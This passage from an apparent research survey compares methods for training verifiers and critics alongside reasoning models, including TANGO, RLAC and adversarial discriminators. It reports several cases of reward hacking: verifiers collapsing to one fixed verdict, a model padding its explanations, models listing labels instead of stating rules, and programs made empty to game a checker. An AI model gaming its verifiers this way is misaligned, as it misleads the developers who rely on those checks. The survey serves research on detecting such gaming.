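*TreePS-RAG* (2026) uses the continuations in reinforcement learning. It arranges attempts as a tree with a search step at each node, and reports consistent gains on seven question sets. *AceSearcher* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) samples several ways of splitting a question, tries each one several times, and trains the model to prefer the split that succeeds most often. It reports an average exact-match gain of 7.6% over its baselines.

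AceSearcher uses a cruder rule for intermediate answers. If a successful attempt and a failed one answer a sub-question differently, training prefers the successful attempt's answer. If Colm also came from Turin, an attempt that wrongly named him as the director of the 1961 film would succeed, and one that correctly named Varden might fail at a later step. Training would then favour "Colm" as the answer to that sub-question.

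Kim and colleagues object to scoring steps by the final answer because a poor query then counts as a success whenever the model reaches the right answer anyway, perhaps from memory.

### Having a judge label each step

The alternative is to have a model read the step. Kim and colleagues had the model QwQ-32B label all 109,664 steps in 31,728 attempts at 2,000 questions. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter checker to reproduce both the labels and the written reasons for them.

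Under its instructions, QwQ-32B must judge a step bad unless it makes a verifiable contribution. A step that confuses two people or films, or repeats a failed search, is bad. Any claim the documents do not confirm counts as a hallucination, even if it agrees with the judge's background knowledge. This rule guards against lucky guesses, but it also rejects correct claims that the corpus cannot confirm. Steps after an error can still be judged good, since a search agent can recover by searching again.

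QwQ-32B was given the answer key and the results of each search. In use, the checker has no answer key, and its prompt contains the current query without its results, so it has to predict whether the search will work. The prompt also presents a thought and the query that follows it as one step with one label. If the reasoner makes a false claim and then writes a sensible query about it, the label cannot mark the claim as wrong and the query as good.

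Kim and colleagues tested the labels by having a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, relabel 500 steps under the same rules. Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Type of step | Steps | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning only | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

Agreement is high where the answer key determines the label and close to chance on pure reasoning. Kim and colleagues attribute the low figure to how subjective it is whether a thought adds "new useful information", and note that only 0.5% of their training steps were of this kind. That rarity limits the effect on their system, but the low agreement is a problem for anyone who wants to label claims separately. Fifty steps is a small sample, and these figures measure agreement between two models, which can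 make the same mistake. The research team also labelled 50 attempts by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps.

### The film question under two methods

Suppose the reasoner's first search returns only the article on the 1998 remake. The table gives invented results for eight continuations from each step, first with Colm born in Leeds, as in the original example, and then in Turin. The last column shows the result of applying Kim and colleagues' rules.

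| Step | Right answers, Colm from Leeds | Right answers, Colm from Turin | Step label in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches "The Glass Harbour director", finds the remake | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | Debatable |
| Claims Colm directed the film, searches for Colm's birthplace | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | Bad: wrong director |
| Instead searches "The Glass Harbour 1961 director", finds the original | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | Good |

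When Colm is from Leeds, both methods catch the error. The continuations also show that the first search contributed to the wrong answer, but not why. When Colm is from Turin, the continuations show nothing wrong, because every route leads to the right answer. Only the step label catches the remake error in both cases, and only if the judge compares the year in the article with the year in the question. In the Turin case, the answer key doesn't help the judge, since the faulty attempt's answer matches it.

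The same kind of mix-up happens in real searches. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a baseline model confused Vernon Sewell with John Sewell and answered at its second step. Their checker marked the mistaken step as bad, and the search continued with other queries and found the right evidence at the eighth step.

### Checking an answer against small facts

Because a report of several paragraphs can't be checked against a single string, *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores it against a list of small facts that a good answer should contain. To build the list, a language model searches for the question, then writes new queries based on each relevant passage until it finds nothing new. It discards passages from the wrong period, extracts facts of about 10 to 20 words, merges near-duplicates, and marks each fact as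 vital (weight 1) or useful (weight 0.5).

A verifier then compares each paragraph of the answer with each fact and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. Each fact keeps its highest score from any paragraph, and the reward is the weighted average:

reward = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight

For the film question, the vital facts might be that Varden directed the 1961 film and that Varden was born in Turin, and a useful extra might be that the film was remade. An answer that gives both vital facts but omits the remake scores 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. An answer that describes Colm's remake and his childhood in Leeds scores 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2.

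The formula does not penalize false statements. An answer that credits Varden in one paragraph and Colm in another can still score 1, because the formula uses the best paragraph for each fact. A correct claim not on the list earns nothing, and the score does not depend on how the reasoner found its facts.

Ma and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier and measured how well its verdicts matched those of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used F1, which here combines precision and recall over verdicts instead of words. The verifier scored 0.70 on individual facts, compared with 0.57 before training and 0.73 for a model with 235 billion parameters. It scored 0.57 on answers to research questions that needed live web pages.

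For short answers, exact matching did better than the trained verifier, scoring 0.82 against 0.77. Using the verifier only to re-examine answers that exact matching had rejected raised the score to 0.94. This second check can improve almost any answer-based label with little extra work. Fact lists take much more work, at one to two hours per question. Ma and colleagues have not yet used the verifier to train a reasoner.

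### Comparing a claim with its evidence

Wei and colleagues train a critic to address a narrower fault, which they call reasoning misalignment, where the documents are relevant and contain the necessary facts but the reasoning departs from them. To create the training data, a weak model and a strong model answer the same question from the same documents. A language model then contrasts the two answers and writes a critique of the weak one, based on the documents. The critic learns to produce such critiques. In use, it critiques a draft, the reasoner revises the draft, and the cycle can repeat.

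On question sets outside its training data, the 8-billion-parameter critic improved final-answer results by 12.1% over self-critique and by 2.2% over an untrained critic with 72 billion parameters. These gains don't measure how often the critiques were true. In training, the critic learns from differences between the strong and weak models' answers, so it learns nothing when both wrongly choose the remake.

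Keeping this critic available after training matters. Kim and colleagues tried using their critic's feedback only to produce better training examples. They showed the model the criticism, had it redo the failed attempt, and trained it on the improved versions. The training statistics improved, but average accuracy fell from 34.5% to 23.8% because the model had learned to write as if it were responding to criticism, even when there was none.

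Research on fact-checking measures more directly how well models judge support. In *Reasoning-CV*, Zheng and Lee (2025) gave models a claim along with the evidence needed to settle it. Their own 8-billion-parameter checker scored 83.0 on claims that required linking four facts, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 79.6. On health claims, their checker scored 78.4 when it only had to separate supported claims from all others, but 65.6 when it also had to distinguish "refuted" from "not enough evidence". The second round of training had raised the two-way score by 2.0 points and lowered the three-way score by 2.1. These models are old now, so the gap between the two scores matters more than their levels. A supervisor needs to distinguish refuted claims from unconfirmed ones because a refuted claim should be dropped, while an unconfirmed one calls for another search.

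Zheng and Lee also found that splitting a claim into parts, a common way to make checking easier, can make the checking worse. On the four-fact claims, the checker Minicheck scored 67.0 when it judged them whole and 53.1 when it judged their parts separately. The film question suggests how this can happen. "Colm directed the 1961 film *The Glass Harbour*" splits into "*The Glass Harbour* is a 1961 film" and "Colm directed *The Glass Harbour*". The article on the original film supports the first part and the article on the remake supports the second, so the false claim passes.

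### When the page is wrong

Suppose a film database wrongly lists Colm as the director of the 1961 original. The claim that Colm directed it then matches its source, including the year, so a critic that looks for departures from the evidence finds no error. Kim and colleagues' rules make this worse because they forbid the judge from using outside knowledge. Zheng and Lee's scores don't cover this case because their evidence was correct by design.

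The answer key would reveal the error here only because Leeds and Turin differ. If they didn't, the remedy would be a second source. Ma and colleagues' wide search for passages would probably find one, but they don't describe how to choose between contradictory facts.

Training can at least expose a model to bad documents. Wei and colleagues mix in passages retrieved for unrelated questions, which teaches the critic to handle irrelevant documents more than false ones. In *Compete to Complete*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the retriever against the answering model. The retriever learns to supply useful documents along with useless ones chosen to mislead, and the answering model learns to tell them apart. They report better answers on seven question sets. A verifier also needs to resist misleading documents, but better answers are only indirect evidence of that skill.

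### Cheap labels or costly ones

Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of this choice. They trained two models from the same search trees with the same settings. They chose the preferred steps for the first model by final answers alone, and for the second they added the checker's verdict with a weight of 0.3.

| | Final answers only | With step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average exact match | 32.7% | 34.5% |
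| Correct answers with a flawed step | 40.3% | 26.8% |

The gain in accuracy is small and somewhat sensitive to the weight. With a weight of 0.5, accuracy fell to 31.4%, below that of the model without step labels. The drop in flawed steps is much larger, although QwQ-32B both labelled the checker's training data and judged which steps were flawed. Step labels may not be the only way to reduce flaws. The search agent from *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025) was trained on rewards from a tree search that favours short paths to the answer. It had flaws in 21.6% of its correct attempts, though it answered fewer questions correctly.

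A builder who only wants better answers can therefore get most of the improvement from an answer key and some continuations. *ProRAG* (2026) and Kim and colleagues both keep the final answer in the reward even after obtaining step-level scores. A builder who wants a supervisor has to pay for at least some step labels, but can save money by choosing which attempts to label. A wrong answer already shows that an attempt failed, and continuations can often locate the error. These cheap labels can't reveal errors in attempts that reached the right answer, so those are the attempts worth paying someone to read.

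## How to reward the verifier

Because step labels are costly, a jointly trained verifier usually needs a reward that a program can compute. ARR rewards its verifier based on the verifier's own answer and on whether its replies contain the right one. Three other systems reward checking more directly. In TANGO, the system from *RL Tango*, the verifier earns a reward when its verdict on a solution agrees with the answer key. In Liu and colleagues' Generative Adversarial Reasoner, the verifier earns that reward and another for telling reference solutions from the reasoner's own. In RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), the verifier earns a reward for naming an error that an outside check confirms.

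### Agreement with the answer key

TANGO's verifier reads a solution, writes a short analysis of each step that ends in "correct" or "incorrect", and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward is

verifier reward = match + 0.8 × format score

where match is 1 if the final verdict agrees with the key and 0 if it does not. The format score starts at 1 and falls if, for example, the verifier gives no reasons for its step verdicts. The reward does not depend on whether the step verdicts are right, because the training data has no step labels to compare them with.

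The reasoner nevertheless learns from those step verdicts. In a solution with K steps, each approved step earns the reasoner 1/K and each rejected step −1/K. TANGO normalises these rewards across all the steps in the group and, as in *DeepSeekMath*, gives each token the sum for its own step and all later ones. It then mixes this step advantage with the ordinary outcome advantage:

advantage = (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage

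Suppose a group consists of two four-step solutions that both reach the right answer. They receive the same outcome reward, so their outcome advantages are zero. The verifier approves every step of the first solution but rejects the last two steps of the second. That makes six step rewards of +0.25 and two of −0.25, which normalise to +0.58 and −1.73.

| Tokens in | Step advantage, solution 1 | Step advantage, solution 2 |
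|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | +2.31 | −2.31 |
| Step 2 | +1.73 | −2.89 |
| Step 3 | +1.15 | −3.46 |
| Step 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1, so tokens in the third step of the second solution get a total advantage of −0.35. TANGO's developers then gradually lower α to 0.001, which changes the advantage of the same tokens to −0.003. They want the verifier to guide the reasoner early, while it is still exploring, and to reduce the risk of reward hacking later. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the verifier with almost no influence by the time the reasoner is strongest. TANGO's results therefore provide little evidence about how the verifier would hold up if the reasoner kept training hard against it.

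TANGO's developers also argue that it resists hacking because it samples each verdict, which makes the reward partly random. This defence seems weak, because sampling does not remove a consistent bias, the kind of error that *Wrong the Same Way* linked to hacking.

Rewarding only the final verdict should also make the step verdicts more accurate, because the verifier writes them first and training should favour analyses that lead to right final verdicts. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) applies the same rule to a single model that alternates between reasoning and criticising itself, and argues that the rule penalises false judgements that lead to a wrong final critique. The rule does not penalise false judgements when the final critique is still right.

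An example in *RL Tango*'s appendix shows the difference. The problem is to count the integers n for which the square root of (log(n²) − (log n)²) / (log n − 3) is a real number. The correct count is 901: n = 1 and every integer from 100 to 999. The reasoner answers 1000, and the verifier rejects the solution, which earns it full reward for the verdict. However, its explanation confuses ranges of log n with ranges of n, wrongly excludes n = 1, and concludes that there are 899 integers, from 101 to 999. TANGO's reasoner does not see the explanation, but a person who relied on it would still get a wrong answer.

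The rule also lets the verifier score well without checking solutions. Early in training, most of the reasoner's solutions are wrong, so a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is usually right. Once all its sampled checks of a solution give the same verdict, GRPO provides almost no learning signal. TANGO reports that its verifier quickly collapsed into always answering "incorrect".

Their remedy multiplies the verifier's advantage on each solution by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind, right or wrong. If a batch contains 10 right solutions and 90 wrong ones, each right solution counts √(90/10) = 3 times as much as each wrong one. The wrong solutions still outweigh the right ones in total, but by 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Liu and colleagues worry about the opposite drift, towards approving everything. That becomes an easy strategy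 once the reasoner is mostly right, and the same weights would then make each of the rarer wrong solutions count for more.

TANGO first trains its verifier alone for 40 steps, so that the reasoner does not start by learning from useless feedback. It then updates the verifier once for every three updates of the reasoner, until the reasoner has had 200 updates. The reasoner starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and the verifier starts from the general Qwen2.5-7B, which is worse at mathematics.

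TANGO averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer key alone. The gains were similar with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of the most striking results rest on few questions. On AIME 2025, for example, accuracy doubled from 10% to 20%, which is three more problems out of 30. The rise from 74.6% to 81.4% on the 500 questions of MATH-500 is firmer evidence. TANGO also beat PRIME, an earlier system that updates its verifier during training but uses supervised learning and has the verifier output scores instead of written checks. In a longer run of 300 steps, TANGO averaged 49.5% and PRIME 44.8%.

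The verifier learned to check steps. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with annotated errors, it scored 43.9, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of the verifier's starting model, scored 32.6. The verifier was trained without step labels, yet it slightly outperformed the best specialised checker of similar size, which scored 42.1. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 49.3 with only a prompt, so a developer who can run a larger model may get a better step checker by prompting it than by training a small one.

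In a graded version of this rule, the verifier gives a probability instead of a verdict. The critic in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reads an unfinished attempt and predicts the reward r that the reasoner will get at the end. If it predicts v, its own reward is 1 − (r − v)², which is highest on average when v is the true probability of success. For example, when 30% of attempts succeed from a given point, a critic that predicts 0.3 averages 0.79, while one that always predicts failure averages 0.70.

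Those odds depend on which reasoner finishes the attempt. The paper reports that even a strong model, GPT-5, predicts them poorly without enough knowledge of the particular reasoner. This is a good argument for joint training, since the right prediction changes whenever the reasoner does. For that reason, the paper alternates updates to the critic and the reasoner. But a forecast of success, like a score from continuations, can miss a faulty step in an attempt that still reaches the right answer.

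### Telling reference reasoning from the reasoner's own

Liu and colleagues cut the reasoner's working into slices of about 320 tokens, and their verifier, which they call a discriminator, marks each slice as sound or unsound. The reasoner's reward is 1 for a correct final answer plus the share of its slices that the discriminator approves. So a wrong answer with every slice approved earns as much as a right answer with every slice rejected.

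The discriminator's own reward has two parts, with the second at half weight:

discriminator reward = R_d + 0.5 × R_a

R_d = average of log D(x) over reference slices + average of log(1 − D(x)) over the reasoner's slices

R_a = share of slice verdicts that agree with whether the final answer was correct

D(x) is the discriminator's estimated probability that slice x came from a reference solution. The first part comes from generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a model trained to distinguish its images from real ones.

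The best strategy for earning R_d follows from a short calculation. Suppose a slice x appears with frequency p among the reference slices and q among the reasoner's. Its contribution to R_d is p log D + q log(1 − D). Setting the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero gives

D = p / (p + q)

A slice four times as common in the reasoner's work as in the references should therefore score 0.2, whether or not its logic holds. Truth affects the score only if true slices are relatively more common in the references than in the reasoner's work. If the reasoner learned to imitate the references perfectly, every slice would score 0.5 and the scores would carry no information.

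R_a ties the discriminator's verdicts to the answer key, but only crudely. Suppose a wrong answer rests on ten slices, nine sound and one faulty. A discriminator that judges every slice accurately agrees with the final result on only one and earns 0.1, while one that rejects all ten earns 1.0. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this signal is noisy. Before joint training, they train the discriminator on slices from 10% of the training set, labelled sound or unsound by OpenAI's o4-mini, so that it starts with some ability to tell sound reasoning from unsound.

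Slice length affects how much the discriminator can learn. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was between 61.3% and 61.5% with slices of 320 to 560 tokens, but only 57.4% with 160 tokens and 56.5% with 1,120. Liu and colleagues explain that short slices often contain no visible error, while very long ones nearly always contain at least one, so at either extreme most slices get the same label.

The discriminator writes a brief analysis, then its verdict, then a fuller explanation. To save time, Liu and colleagues stop it after 128 tokens, which usually cuts off the explanation. This reduced training from 43 hours to 19, and accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 60.8% without the limit. It also shows that the fuller explanation does not affect the verdict, and neither part of the reward depends on whether that explanation is true. An assessor should therefore not treat it as the discriminator's reason for approving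 a slice.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the final-answer reward, stopped the reasoner after three slices, and trained it only on the discriminator's scores. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 57.7%, compared with 56.3% for standard training on final answers, and training took 6 hours instead of 16. They suggest that the method could extend to mathematical proofs, which have no short answer to check.

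This is the most interesting result for supervising work without an answer key, but the experiment still relied on outside knowledge. The discriminator had learned from o4-mini's labels and from reference solutions, and a developer working on unsolved problems would have neither. The discriminator also saw only the opening of each attempt, and the test problems were of the same general kind as the training problems.

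A discriminator can also teach a reasoner to imitate another model's style. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's, using a dataset that contains both models' reasoning for each problem. They then trained the reasoner against it without showing the reasoner any of Gemini's text. Ten students from three institutions compared 200 of the reasoner's slices with Gemini's. They picked out Gemini's slices 82.3% of the time before the reasoner had this training and 55.9% of the time afterwards, where guessing would give 50%.

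Liu and colleagues present this as a way to pass on a teacher's style of reasoning, and they measured resemblance, not accuracy. This is a concern for supervision because the reward for telling two sources apart works just as well when neither is more truthful. A reasoner on the film question could learn to write "Let me double-check the year before relying on this article" because careful reference solutions contain such sentences, and still conclude that Colm directed the 1961 film. The discriminator might then approve the slice because it sounds careful.

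### Errors that an outside check confirms

*RLAC* (2025) addresses outputs that can go wrong in many ways, such as a biography with dozens of claims or a program that must handle any input. Let a be an output for the prompt s, and let C(s) be the set of requirements it has to meet. R(s, a, c) is 1 if the output meets requirement c and 0 if it does not. An output is correct only if it meets every requirement, so the reasoner should maximise the expected value of the product

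∏ R(s, a, c), over all c in C(s)

Each factor is 0 or 1, so the product equals the smallest factor, and the goal becomes

max over reasoners of E[ min over c of R(s, a, c) ]

A program may have infinitely many possible test inputs, so nobody can find this minimum by checking them all. RLAC instead has a critic read the prompt and the output and choose one requirement that the output probably fails. The average of R over the critic's choices can't be lower than the minimum, and it equals the minimum if the critic always finds a failed requirement when there is one. This gives

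max over reasoners, min over critics, of E[ R(s, a, c) ], with c chosen by the critic

The two goals are equivalent only if the critic is ideal. A real critic misses some errors, so the reasoner sometimes receives reward for incorrect outputs. A correct output loses reward only if the outside check, which RLAC calls the validator, makes a mistake, so the critic cannot cause false rejections by itself. Neither TANGO nor the Generative Adversarial Reasoner has this useful property.

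Suppose a biography says that Ilse Varden was born in Turin and directed both the 1961 film and the 1998 remake. If the critic questions the birthplace, the validator finds the claim true, and the reasoner gets 1 and the critic 0. If the critic questions the remake, the validator finds the claim false, and the reasoner gets 0 and the critic 1.

RLAC updates both models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. The reasoner's better output is one that survived the critic's objection, and the critic's better output is an objection that the validator confirmed. The critic writes four objections to each biography and two to each program, which gives DPO both good and bad objections to compare.

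The critic could also earn reward by inventing a false claim and attributing it to the biography. To prevent this, the critic has to give the number of the sentence it objects to, and the validator confirms that the sentence makes the claim before checking the claim against Wikipedia. For programs, the critic writes a test input, and the validator compares the outputs of the reasoner's program and a reference program on that input. The reference programs came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which also served as one of the two reasoners. The developers kept only reference programs that did well on the dataset's own tests, but the validator would still miss a mistake that the reasoner's program and the reference program made in the same way.

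RLAC raised the share of true claims in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. The share fell slightly at first, to 64.1%, while the critic was still flagging trivial or nonexistent errors. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks, compared with RLAC's 77,000. On code, RLAC did only slightly better than a method that rewarded passing the dataset's tests. Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, it averaged 56.6% across the coding benchmarks, compared with 55.9%, but it used 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million.

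RLAC also replaced the validator's answers with random ones. The share of true claims in biographies by Qwen3-4B then fell slightly, from 61.9% to 60.7%. With the real validator, it rose to 81.7%. The contest between reasoner and critic therefore produced no improvement without a validator that had the facts.

### Frozen verifiers against jointly trained ones

All three systems update the verifier throughout training, which takes extra computation and makes the run less stable. The clearest evidence on whether this is worthwhile comes from Liu and colleagues, who added the parts of their system one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter reasoner.

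| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Key and an ordinary 1.5B model as frozen critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Key and the discriminator, frozen after its initial training | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Joint training, discriminator rewarded by R_a only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Joint training, discriminator rewarded by R_d only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Joint training, both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

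On AIME 2024, a well-prepared frozen discriminator added 2.3 points to standard training, and updating it added another 2.7. Liu and colleagues averaged each figure over 30 runs, but the test has only 30 problems, so the extra 2.7 points mean less than one more problem solved per run. The gain on AIME 2025 is similar, which makes a chance result less likely.

Surprisingly, R_d helped more than R_a, even though R_d doesn't use the answer key and R_a does. This may be because the reference solutions passed on some of the skill of the stronger model that wrote them. It is hard to tell, because the table shows only how well the reasoner did, not how often the discriminator was right.

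*RLAC* measures the critic itself by comparing a frozen critic with a jointly trained one on programming problems. The share of the frozen critic's test inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the jointly trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The reasoner facing the frozen critic also ended up slightly less accurate, at 92.1% against 93.3%, which suggests that the detection rate didn't fall simply because there were fewer errors left to find. The accuracy gap is only two problems out of 164, so the detection rates are the stronger evidence. The frozen critic's tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and the reasoner avoided them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs.

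The biographies tell a more complicated story. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B and count claims per eight-sentence biography.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Random validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Jointly trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

Training with the frozen critic produced the higher share of true claims, partly because the reasoner learned to claim less. The RLAC paper therefore regards the frozen critic's score as inflated. That is fair if readers want informative biographies, since joint training produced 3.8 more true claims and 1.1 more false ones. However, RLAC's stated goal is an output with no false claims, and by that standard the biographies from training with the frozen critic were better. The objective does not reward a reasoner for including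 information, so a reasoner could satisfy it by writing very little.

The critics differed more clearly. About 81% of the frozen critic's objections were soon to true claims. Since about 82% of the claims in that reasoner's test biographies were true, choosing a claim at random would have worked about as well. By the sixteenth round, about 40% of the jointly trained critic's objections were to false claims, although only about 18% of claims were false. The comparison is rough because the critics' figures come from training and the claim counts from testing, but it suggests that joint training kept the critic useful after the frozen one had lost nearly all its skill.

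TANGO's experiment with a frozen verifier is weaker evidence. It used two 1.5-billion-parameter models on a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words. The reasoner made no progress for 20 steps, improved as α fell, and finished below a reasoner trained with the answer key alone. But the verifier had received only brief training before being frozen, mainly in the required format. The result shows that a poor verifier does harm, but not whether a good one would have become less useful as the reasoner changed. The reverse experiment, which froze the reasoner instead, is more informative. The verifier improved and then quickly levelled off, apparently because it had run out of new mistakes to learn from.

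A verifier that starts out good can become a poor training signal if it is frozen. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter reasoners against frozen judges of the same size and compared the reasoners by Elo rating, which summarises head-to-head results. With a specially trained judge that reasoned before its verdict, the reasoner's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. A reasoner trained against an ordinary judge was at 542 at the same step. A specially trained judge that gave verdicts without reasoning produced much better results. Its reasoner peaked at 961 and stayed ahead of the one trained against the judge's untrained counterpart throughout. The paper also found that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test was not necessarily the best one to train against. Stopping training at the peak would avoid the decline with less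 compute than joint training, provided the developer has an independent measure to locate the peak.

Joint training can keep a verifier from falling behind, but it does not fix false alarms. In *RLVP* (2026), a model judged whether its own attempts had broken a rule. It caught every violation but also flagged about 6% of cases that were not violations. When every attempt at a task failed, so that final results gave no guidance, training on these judgements had no effect. A simple program that applied the same rule worked in every run. Freezing the judging model made no difference, so *RLVP* attributes the failure to the false alarms rather than to changes in that model during training. False alarms need another remedy, such as RLAC's validator, which discards objections it can't confirm.

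### Critics on larger models

The three systems used small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. AI companies have since described joint training at a much larger scale, usually with one model in both roles.

According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model writes several responses to an open-ended request and then, as a critic, compares them in pairs against written criteria. Some of these criteria are meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot first trained the model to judge using collections of human and other preferences. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic using the model's current attempts at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Moonshot hopes that practice on these tasks also improves the critic's judgement of creative writing or long reports.

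This combines TANGO's rule with the assumption that the critic's skills will transfer to other tasks. Some probably will, such as noticing when a conclusion doesn't follow. But an answer key for mathematics can't correct a critic's preference for confident prose. The report also describes the benefit without comparing the updated critic with a frozen one.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar approach for models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, which use 13 billion and 49 billion of them, respectively, for each token. DeepSeek still relies on rules and test cases where they work. For tasks that are harder to check, the reasoner itself now judges attempts against written criteria, replacing a separately trained scoring model. Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other abilities. DeepSeek says that this makes the scores highly robust and requires few human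 annotations, but it gives no figures.

When one model plays both roles, the verifier is never weaker than the reasoner, but it is likely to share the reasoner's gaps in knowledge. A model that believes Colm directed the 1961 film will probably approve that claim when it reads its own answer. Neither company's method includes an outside check on open-ended tasks comparable to RLAC's validator.

When there is no answer key, developers can reward a critic for its effect on the reasoner. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards for the critic, all from a judge model. In the first, the judge scores only the critique, on six criteria including specificity and faithfulness. In the second, the judge gets the answers from before and after revision but not the critique, and gives 1 for an improvement, 0.5 for no change and 0 for a decline.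 In the third, the judge gets the critique and both answers, and scores whether the critique identified a real weakness that the revision then fixed.

The second reward can give a critic full credit for a complaint that misses the real error. For example, the critic might complain that Colm's biography is unreliable, and the reasoner might happen to notice the wrong year while rereading and improve the answer. The third reward would prevent this if the judge can recognise the real weakness, but a judge that can do so reliably can already do most of what the developer wanted the verifier to do.

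### How much each reward needs to know

The verifiers' rewards draw on outside knowledge in different ways.

| System | Source of truth for the verifier's reward | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| TANGO | Answer key for every question | 7B reasoner and verifier |
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | Reference solutions and answer key, after initial labels from o4-mini | 7B reasoner with 1.5B discriminator, or 8B for both |
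| RLAC | Wikipedia or a reference program for every objection | 4B to 8B |
| Kimi K2 | Checkable tasks, with the hope of transfer to others | Over 1T |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Written criteria and a small set of human annotations | 284B and 1.6T |

Joint training keeps the verifier trained on the reasoner's current mistakes, and in these experiments that brought modest gains over a well-prepared frozen verifier. However, it does not provide the ground truth the verifier needs. RLAC's run with random labels shows this most clearly. Liu and colleagues' run without final answers is only a partial exception, because a stronger model's solutions replaced the answer key.

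A verifier's need for ground truth during training matters less if it can work without ground truth afterward. TANGO's verifier can, at least in mathematics, where it checked ProcessBench solutions without an answer key. RLAC's critic is much more dependent on ground truth. It is instructed to name an error in every biography, and even after joint training, most of the claims it flagged were true. Checking its objections against Wikipedia provided a signal that trained a much more accurate reasoner, but a person with only the critic would spend more than half the time investigating true claims.

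## How a verifier is fooled, and how to find out

Finding out whether a verifier is being fooled takes a second measurement that does not depend on its verdicts.

### Blind spots

Arunkumar and colleagues could make that measurement exactly because they had a complete list of valid reasons for each access-control decision. They gave each explanation a true score, an F1 that falls if the explanation misses a relevant fact or cites an irrelevant one. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a verifier that rewarded explanations for citing enough facts to settle the decision. The verifier's one flaw was that it did not penalize extra facts.

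On rules the model had not trained on, the verifier's average score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training the same model on the true score raised that score to 0.871. The model fooled the verifier by padding its reasons. One late explanation cited eight facts when three settled the decision.

The padded explanations cited more facts, up from 6.0 to 7.5 per explanation in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. They also became eight to ten words shorter, so a length check would have missed the padding. An assessor should therefore list what the verifier fails to penalise and count those things directly.

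A summary score can hide padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padding model on real access policies, it still cited nearly every fact. It had the highest F1 of all the versions they tested, because long lists happened to score well on F1 for those policies, but its precision, which they reported separately, was tied for the lowest.

Changing the question can also expose a verifier's blind spot. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and has to state the general rule behind them. Some models trained with reinforcement learning, including GPT-5, instead listed each example's label, which satisfies a verifier that checks only the labels. A stricter check also tries the output on a logically equivalent version of the task, where a real rule still works but a list of labels does not. In controlled training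 runs, the looser check produced the shortcut and the stricter one eliminated it. For the film question, an assessor could swap Varden's and Colm's birthplaces in the retrieved pages and see whether the reasoner's answer changes accordingly.

### Easy games

In joint training, the verifier's reward depends partly on what the reasoner writes, so the reasoner and verifier can raise that reward by making the verifier's job easier. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two such collapses in a model trained both to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. As verifier, the model gives each program a score v from 0 to 1. Test cases determine y, which is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Without safeguards, the verifier's reward is the average of 1 − |v − y| over the two programs.

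In the first collapse, which Singh and colleagues call the safe bet, the verifier scores every program 0.5 and gets a reward of 0.5 every time. A verifier that was right more than half the time would get a higher average reward by scoring each program 0 or 1, so the safe bet should arise mainly when the verifier can't yet tell good programs from bad. Singh and colleagues removed the incentive by giving no reward for a score more than 0.2 away from the truth.

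The second collapse, the empty-solution loop, starts when the verifier trains on pairs of wrong programs. The verifier's reward is highest when the programs are obviously wrong. Because the same model also writes the programs, it can drift towards writing empty or trivial ones, which the verifier correctly scores near 0. The verification reward is high while the share of programs that pass their tests falls. Singh and colleagues prevented the loop by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

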